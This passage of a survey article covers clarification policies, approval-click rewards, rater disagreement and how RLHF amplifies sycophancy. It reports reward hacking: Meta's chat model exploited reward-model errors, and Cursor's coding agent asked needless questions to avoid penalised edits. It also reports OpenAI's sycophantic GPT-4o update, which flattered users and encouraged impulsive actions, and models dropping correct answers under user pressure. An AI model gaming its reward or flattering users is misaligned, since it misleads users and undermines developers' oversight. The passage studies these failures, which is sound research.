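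Saparina and Lapata argue that listing too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one, at least where safety matters. They also report that their model's answers were 83.0% similar to the correct ones, compared with 75.1% for an earlier system that asks clarifying questions. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison doesn't settle whether listing is better than asking.

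### Policies that adjust to the cost of asking

The best choice also depends on the setting. Someone at a desk can skim a list of five readings, but someone listening to a voice assistant while driving can't. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that receives the costs as part of its instructions and adjusts its behaviour to them. Its reward is

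reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that asking a question and listing a second reading would each raise expected accuracy by 15 points, and that the second reading takes 15 more words.

| | Net gain from asking | Net gain from listing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 0.7 | +13 | +4.5 | ask |
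| α = 20, β = 0.1 | −5 | +13.5 | list |
| α = 20, β = 5 | −5 | −60 | guess |

One copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B played the user and another played the assistant in many conversations with different penalties. For each request, the researchers worked out which sequence of actions did best on average over all the readings. They then trained the assistant only on conversations that followed that sequence, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

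On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the trained assistant averaged a reward of 6.6, compared with 1.3 for always answering at once and −34.5 for the same model given only a prompt explaining the penalties. On questions about financial documents, it averaged 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking. It also behaved sensibly with penalties not used in training.

Larger models didn't necessarily respond to the stated costs. The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA as the cost of asking rose.

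| | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions more often when the penalty for asking was higher. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but still listed several readings in 58% of its conversations when the penalty was 5 points per word. Its answers were more accurate than the trained model's, but its reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9.

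The trained model was better at adjusting how often it asked than at choosing which requests to ask about. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best course of action. The model made the correct change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on the financial questions. When a change in β affected whether the model should list the readings, it made the correct change in only 9% of cases on AmbigQA and 14% on the financial questions.

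Real users don't state costs as numbers, and the researchers leave inferring them from feedback to future work. A description in words may sometimes be enough. In LHAW, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the busy executive fewer questions.

Once trained, a policy like this needs little computation because the model doesn't simulate replies before it decides. REVOIR needs more, but a developer can change its penalties or apply it to a new kind of task without retraining it.

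### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models written guidance on unclear requests, but it doesn't quantify how likely each reading is or how bad each outcome would be. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists misunderstanding a task as one way an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong goal. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the spec, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

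This is close to the value-of-information test, because both focus on doubts that would change the action. The possible mistakes also differ in severity. Sorting the files when the user wanted them deleted does little harm, but deleting them when the user wanted them sorted is disastrous.

Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, tells Claude to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Taken alone, that phrase covers how uncertain the assistant is, but not how much a wrong guess would matter. An assistant could be just as unsure about which font to use as about which client should receive a report, but only the second is likely to justify a question.

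OpenAI also gives its models defaults for some ambiguities. When a model can't tell whether a message continues the earlier task or changes the subject, it should assume the earlier context still applies if that is plausible. This default would give the right result for the user in an earlier section who listed certain bank customers and then asked for "the count".

thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, says the rule on stating assumptions and asking questions is a guideline, the lowest level of instruction. In the October 2025 version, explicit instructions can override a guideline, and so can hints from the context or the user's history. An assistant could therefore ask fewer questions of a user who has shown impatience with them, much as if α had risen.

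OpenAI writes defaults because it considers it impractical for a model to derive its behaviour from general principles on the fly, and says that doing so makes the model less predictable. This is also an argument against calculating everything afresh for each request. With REVOIR, an assistant might ask about one request and guess at a very similar one because the two produced slightly different lists of readings. A fixed rule avoids this inconsistency, but the assistant will sometimes ask when correcting a wrong guess would have taken less effort.

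OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a later revision of the Model Spec, from August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. An assistant can state an assumption very briefly. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn, but it put "(1947)" after the film's title, so a user who meant the 1994 remake could see that the answer was about a different film.

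## Approval clicks as a measure of what users want

The methods in the previous section all require a measure of how good a result is for the user. Researchers can compare a result with a known answer, but a company that runs an assistant can usually see only what users do next, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, carrying on with the conversation or leaving. The simplest model of preference assumes that a response the user approves of is the response the user wanted.

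### Predicting a thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the language model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions and tested each new public version against the previous one for a week on randomly chosen users. The goal was to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). People talk to these characters mostly for entertainment, so many of the conversations have no task.

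Two kinds of model scored the responses. The main one was a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons by paid annotators. The others, called user signal models, each estimated the probability that a real user would take a particular action after a response, such as pressing thumbs-up, reacting with a heart, or sending another message within ten minutes. To train them, the team labelled each logged response 1 if the action had followed and 0 if it hadn't.

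The reward model scored responses from version 12, released in November 2024, higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, the highest figure for any version, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. Breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they cite this failure as one reason not to use the signal models directly in reinforcement learning. They don't say how much those models contributed to version 12's reward, so the episode is better evidence against optimizing any learned score too hard than against using clicks in particular.

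They now aim to keep that preference rate below 65%. But version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2% even though its rate reached 68.1% on users' conversations. The 27-point gap between users' and testers' conversations was probably a better warning sign than the high rate.

### Why the button discourages questions

Nie and colleagues noticed that users often don't click thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question, then click it when they get a concrete answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up clicks therefore scores long answers above questions.

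Suppose a thousand people send an assistant the same ambiguous request. The assistant is right for 600 of them if it answers at once, and for 950 if it asks a clarifying question first. One in ten people press thumbs-up after a right answer, one in a hundred after a question, and nobody after a wrong answer.

| | Clicks on the first reply | Clicks on the later answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 60 | – | 60 |
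| Asks first | 10 | 95 | 105 |

Asking a question first produces more right answers and more clicks. But the signal model scores one response at a time, so it gives the immediate answer 6% and the question 1%. Meta's training would favor the immediate answer, because it treats the conversation so far as fixed and improves only the next response. Unlike the single-turn raters in an earlier section, the user does see the later answer, but their click counts toward that answer rather than the question that led to it. In this example, counting clicks from the whole conversation would remove the bias against asking.

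Predicting whether the user continues the conversation could have the opposite bias, since a question invites a reply. People also continue when a response was wrong and they have to explain themselves again.

Nie and colleagues name three other biases. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to reward flattery. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict clicks by recognising the type without judging the response. The model also relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues give no figures for how large these biases are.

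The team settled on using predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation only to help choose training examples. Before training a new version, they have existing models write several responses to real messages, rank the responses with these predictions as extra scores, and keep the best. This limits the damage because ranking can only choose among responses the models already write, while reinforcement learning can keep moving a model toward whatever the score favours. In a small study, both predictions agreed closely with the annotators' reward model, which is reassuring but also suggests that the clicks added little new information.

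A different reward can make an assistant ask too many questions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on feedback from use. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

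### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users when it should have disagreed or urged caution. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

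OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

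The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of responses, and usage. OpenAI was judging the model partly by the clicks it had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to earn them without becoming more useful would have passed.

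OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the case doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, said more bluntly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also described thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the update may mainly have changed how much influence the clicks had, rather than whether OpenAI used them.

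### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. In their idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each response like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

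This is the Boltzmann formula from the first section, except that it starts from the model's existing behavior. Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters choose the agreeing response over the correction 55% of the time, so the agreeing response scores 0.2 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, both in this case and when the correction scores 0.2 higher instead.

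| β | Agreeing scores higher | Correcting scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The same training reduces sycophancy if responses that correct the user score higher.

Real responses don't all have the same score, so Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition. For a given message, sycophancy increases exactly when

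average of exp(β × score) over agreeing responses > average of exp(β × score) over corrections

When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average scores, but when β is large, the highest scores matter most and the effect on agreement can reverse. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten corrections is excellent and scores 3. Agreeing responses have the higher average (1 against 0.3), so weak training with β = 0.5 raises agreement from 20% to 23%. With β = 2, the excellent corrections become much more likely, and agreement falls from 20% to 4%.

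The raters' bias should also be measured carefully, as the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of an agreeing response and a correction, where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing response. Suppose P is 60% for nine pairs in ten and 1% for the tenth, where the agreeing response is outrageous. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average is slightly negative, so weak training reduces sycophancy. This result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly. If it doesn't, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

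Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the response, since people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer to see it confirmed. Thumbs-up clicks always come from the person who wrote the message. The idea is plausible, but they don't test it.

### What the experiments found

The team tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored all the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

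The team then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

These results support the account of how training amplifies a bias in the reward. They are weaker evidence on whether human raters caused that bias, since the team didn't collect human judgements. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so the reward models may have given higher scores to a more encouraging style. Not every question involved a false belief, either; one was about the model's favourite colour and included blue as a suggestion.

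The three reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and gave similar results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found larger differences among five reward models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the worst model switched to the user's wrong suggestion in 55.3% of the cases where it had favoured the right answer. The best model did so in 21.9%.

Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. That later training starts with example answers, before any preference training, so the habit may begin there. When the user named an alternative,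 most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which predicts little change when the original model is nearly certain to correct the user.

### How much people prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three collections of human judgements. A language model rated whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with the user. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

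| | HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the simple view that people reward flattery. But training can amplify even a weak preference, and a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to favor agreement in general. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses to their own messages, most resembles approval clicks, and it showed a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral and personal claims. The collections also differ in other ways, so this only modestly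 supports Shapira and colleagues' conjecture.

Replacing human judgements with a language model's doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a language model as the judge. The judge's scoring instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness, and one set told it to reward avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 training steps, models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressed values. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The team had picked these 20 values as likely to produce this effect. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, agreement rose for some and fell for others.

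They also measured the effect of personal information, which OpenAI had been unsure about, by testing 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

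The comparison is sound because only the profile changed and the messages stayed the same. But the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, they suggest that giving an assistant personal information to resolve ambiguity, such as which London a user means, may also make it less likely to correct the user's mistakes.

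### When clicks are useful

Developers have good reasons to keep using clicks. Clicks come from real users with real requests, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions. Across ten updates to an assistant, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. Users who gave more of them were also more likely to keep using the product long term.

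The correlation shows that developers can predict clicks, but not that clicks identify the response users wanted. The paper recommends combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the score alone mainly measures positive tone.

Clicks are more informative when they are part of the task. Accepting a code suggestion puts the code into the program, whereas pressing thumbs-up only records an opinion. Cursor also trains a model that suggests code as people type, using records of which suggestions they accept. It reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer they didn't want. However, a programmer can still accept code with a mistake they haven't noticed.

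The evidence supports using clicks to find bad responses, and as one score among several when choosing training examples. It doesn't support treating clicks as the goal, even if all users approved of the same things. Developers also need at least one test that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval, such as whether the assistant corrects a false claim or asks when a request is ambiguous. It is still uncertain how much harm training on clicks does by itself, because neither Meta nor OpenAI has reported training the same model with and without clicks while changing nothing else.

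## One score for users who want different things

Paid raters avoid some of the problems with approval clicks, but they don't all want the same thing, and a reward model has to combine their judgements into one score for each response. For the earlier question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", a rater thinking of the 2016 film will accept the answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a rater thinking of the 1967 film will reject it. The reward model receives the question, the responses and the raters' choices, but not which film each rater meant.

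In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this hidden context, meaning facts that shaped a person's judgement but are absent from the data the reward model sees. These include how the rater read the request, the rater's tastes and circumstances, and the instructions the rater was following. In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

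### Training as an election

Suppose 60% of raters have the 2016 film in mind, 40% have the 1967 film in mind, and all of them compare three responses. Response A names Scarlett Johansson, Response B lists both films with their actors, and Response C asks which film the user means. The 60% rank A first because it is short and right, then B, then C. The 40% rank B first, then C, and put A last because it is wrong.

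The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option points for its place on every ballot. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names one actor | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: lists both films | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: asks which film | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. A response's average score is also the expected number of other responses it beats for a randomly chosen rater. B beats A for 40% of raters and C for all of them, so its average is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

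Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a response to one drawn at random from the same set. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and raters who compare random pairs from a finite set, with each pair compared equally often. A small penalty on large scores ensures exactly one best solution.

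The proof considers the point at which no change to any score would improve the fit. At that point, every response a satisfies

λ × score of a + sum of predicted P(a preferred to c) = sum of actual P(a preferred to c)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and both sums run over all the responses c. (A comparison of a with itself counts as ½ on each side.) The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side is the same function of the score for every response, and it rises as the score rises. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

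In the example, B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 58% of raters should prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The model gets each response's total number of wins right, but it gets some of the individual comparisons wrong because no set of three scores can reproduce all of these percentages.

Real training only approximates the theorem's conditions. Data are limited, a neural network can't set each score independently, and the responses that raters see are not a neutral sample. The sample matters because the Borda ranking depends on which responses are compared. If the raters had never seen C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%.

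Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% put B last, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A wins. But if the 40% respond by putting C first, C wins with 1.4, even though every rater actually prefers B to C.

### When the compromise is fair

B is a good choice for this question because everyone gets the right answer and the majority only has to read a few extra words. The Borda count favours responses like B, which nobody minds much, over responses that most people love and the rest can't use.

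A single score goes wrong when one group has much more at stake than the other, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose a right answer on its own is worth 1, a list that includes it 0.9, a clarifying question 0.7 and a wrong answer 0. Response A, which is right for 60% of users, is worth 0.6 on average, while response C, the clarifying question, is worth 0.7, so asking is better than guessing. The reward model still scores A well above C, because the 60% who mildly prefer an immediate answer outnumber the 40% who get a wrong one. When an assistant can't list both readings, for instance because it can book only one flight, training on judgements like these teaches it to guess.

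The Pell Grant example has the same structure. If 80% of customers lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, a response that mentions it adds 3.2 points on average but loses four out of five comparisons with a response that doesn't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. In one of their cases, the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, yet the learned order still differs from the order of average values. They also show that the two orders agree when the differences between raters act like random noise that is independent for each response and equally large for all of them. Developers roughly assume this when they treat disagreement as error.

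Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage, because it limits how far a small group with extreme tastes can shift the result. The Borda count does this by, in effect, replacing each value with its rank among that person's options. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving such a group could be dangerous. For ambiguous requests, a reasonable test of the Borda count is whether the people who are outvoted get a slightly worse answer or a useless one.

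### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and in another, the probability of each of several fixed scores. Training adjusts these predictions until scores drawn at random from the distributions reproduce the raters' choices.

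Ideally, the answer "Scarlett Johansson" would get a wide range of scores, since it is perfect for some users and useless for others, and the clarifying question would get a narrow one. A developer could then rank responses by the low end of each range. With the values above, the worst-served tenth of users get 0 from A, 0.7 from C and 0.9 from B, so asking now ranks above guessing.

The team tried this in 2023 on a public collection of chatbot comparisons. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in one part of the collection and the less harmful one in the rest, and the reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture often preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving them. The distributional models attributed more of the variation to hidden context in the mixture than in either part alone. Ranking responses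 by the low end of the range made these models prefer harmful answers less often, with little loss in judging helpfulness. Ranking by the mean didn't, so the improvement came from the more cautious ranking. The result is now of historical interest. Two conflicting sets of instructions are also probably easier to detect in the data than differences between raters' own interpretations.

A wide range alone doesn't show why people disagree, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two responses can't either. As the first section explained, a 73/27 split could mean that 73% of people consistently prefer one response, or that everyone wavers and picks it 73% of the time. It could also mean that 46% prefer it and the other 54% have no preference but toss a coin because the form requires an answer.

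In all three cases, two people chosen at random disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), but the right response depends on why they disagree. If users have lasting differences in preference, it is right to treat them differently. If each user wavers, it is right to average. If users have no preference, that is a reason to ask or abstain.

Asking the same people twice helps distinguish the first two explanations. If the split is lasting, people repeat their answers. If everyone wavers equally, they contradict themselves 39% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other measures the lasting part exactly. Offering a "no preference" option reveals the third explanation. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data, in which a person's second answer is independent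 of the first, whereas real raters may remember what they said.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* with the version that predicts a mean and a variance. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the size of a range has no fixed meaning. On four datasets with split judgements, this version did about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

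The team then added two rough labels to each response, showing whether it met a low and a high standard of quality. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy on the standard test RewardBench rose from 79.4% to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on the source of the labels. When the team trained the model on the MultiPref dataset instead, adding labels slightly lowered accuracy on another test. The labels came from other reward models and from language models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' judgement. Both tests also treat one response in each pair as simply better, so they don't show whether a model serves people who disagree.

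### Disagreement in real annotation data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often raters disagree and why, using the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been public only as combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In about 39% of the pairs, they preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, the figure was 24%.

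The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. An underspecified request was a cause in 20% of the split pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the database software in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Length was a cause about twice as often, in 38% and 44% of pairs. Mistakes in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

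These figures imply that different readings of the request contributed to disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Those shares are large for a problem that a single question to the user could often solve. The estimate depends on the researchers' reading of the pairs, since nobody asked the raters how they had interpreted the request. Some disagreements over length may also come from different ideas of what the answer was for.

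Ordinary reward models favoured one response almost as strongly when raters were split over which was better as when they agreed. One model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when raters agreed, and 1.34 when they were strongly split. Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem.

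Zhang and colleagues also trained distributional models, with a method that used ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. On MultiPref, their model chose the preferred response about as often as a Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one strongly split pair and one agreed pair, it identified the split one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. A model trained with the 2023 method reached 54.9% on this test but chose the preferred response only 53.3% of the time. A model can therefore predict a range without becoming less accurate at choosing the preferred response, but even the better model detects disagreement poorly.

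A normal curve may also be the wrong shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters' scores often form clusters or opposing camps. A normal curve has a single peak, so a model that uses one may give the highest probability to a middling score that hardly anyone would choose.

Language models that act as judges have similar trouble with split pairs. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of the split pairs and 73.1% of the pairs people agreed on. For underspecified requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. The two groups of responses may also have differed in quality, but an assistant that learns from such a judge would still have an incentive to ask fewer questions, whatever its users want. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training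 automated judges to predict the distribution of human judgements instead of a single verdict.

### Judgements without a settled preference

All these methods assume that a rater has a preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many judgements used in RLHF don't reflect a preference. Political surveys have shown since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently when asked again. On other questions, people form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

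In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a stable preference, and that in 14 the rater had probably constructed one. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, and researchers compared the ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7% of comparisons, although all the comparisons came from only three pairs of requests.

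To see whether inconsistency affects the combined judgement, the researchers measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within topics, such as privacy or self-harm, on which that person had rated at least five requests. They divided this variation by the variation expected among the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. Then they split the raters into a more and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people to judge each request, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also rated harm 13 points higher on average.

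The 18.6% is weaker evidence than the repeated ratings. 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters remained, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent raters remained. Some borderline verdicts would probably flip with any change of raters, especially when only five people decide. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because requests on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who distinguishes a question about preventing self-harm from a dangerous one will have more varied scores than someone who gives the whole topic similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

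Their argument also exposes a gap in Saravanan and colleagues' method. Two raters told to choose the more "helpful" response may take the word to mean different things, one "informative" and the other "emotionally supportive". Both will repeat their answers when asked again, so the disagreement will look like a lasting difference in taste. But the cause is an ambiguous instruction, and the remedy is to rewrite it.

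### The case for a single score

Developers have practical reasons to keep one score. It needs only one judgement per comparison and no record of who made it, and it gives training a fixed target. Finding the cause of a disagreement requires far more data. Under Saravanan and colleagues' formulas, a 95% guarantee of the right decision about one comparison could take about 61,000 single judgements and 15,000 repeated ones if the true values lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds. Such guarantees are pessimistic, and the researchers' simulations succeeded in easier cases with 512 single judgements and at most 64 repeated ones. Even that is many times the three to five judgements per pair in the datasets above.

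A single score is also often appropriate. Raters didn't diverge on 61% of the MultiPref pairs, and for questions of fact or working code, most users want the same thing once the request is clear. Personalisation also has risks. As described in the previous section, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a profile of the user made it agree more often with the user's mistakes.

Recent tests give some support to the single score. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a particular user's stated needs with one written to ignore them. The table shows how often several reward models chose the response that met the user's needs. The general models received no information about the user. The last four rows use the same small Llama model, trained in different ways.

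| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, general | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B, general | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL, personalised | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, personalised | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL, personalised | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, one score | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

The general models beat all the personalised ones. But in the fairest comparison, between models with the same starting point, VPL beat the single-score version by 6 to 10 points in two of the three subjects. The dataset has only one question per user, which puts methods designed to learn from several at a disadvantage. The dataset may also inflate the general models' results. Human raters gave the responses that ignored the user's needs 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others, so a model could often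 pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports a much better result for personalisation. Its reward model scored 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for InternLM2-7B. Results therefore depend heavily on the test, and it is unclear which kind is closer to ordinary use. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from reward models trained to judge personalised responses correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.3. Even trained raters agreed only moderately, perhaps because they were judging responses meant for someone else.

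A single score can handle different readings of a request when the conversation shows which one the user means, because a reward model scores each response in light of the whole conversation. Once a user has said that they mean the 1967 film, for example, nearly all raters will reject "Scarlett Johansson". Lasting differences in taste are harder to handle because users rarely state them. For those, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can end up selecting one target from several acceptable answers.

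## Assuming that people choose rationally apart from random error

Even an assistant that serves only one person can misread that person if it wrongly models how they choose. The Boltzmann-rational model, for example, treats every error as random, so an assistant that uses it can misread someone whose errors follow a pattern. Researchers call such a model misspecified, meaning that its false assumptions about people can distort the assistant's inferences.

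### The short-sighted walker

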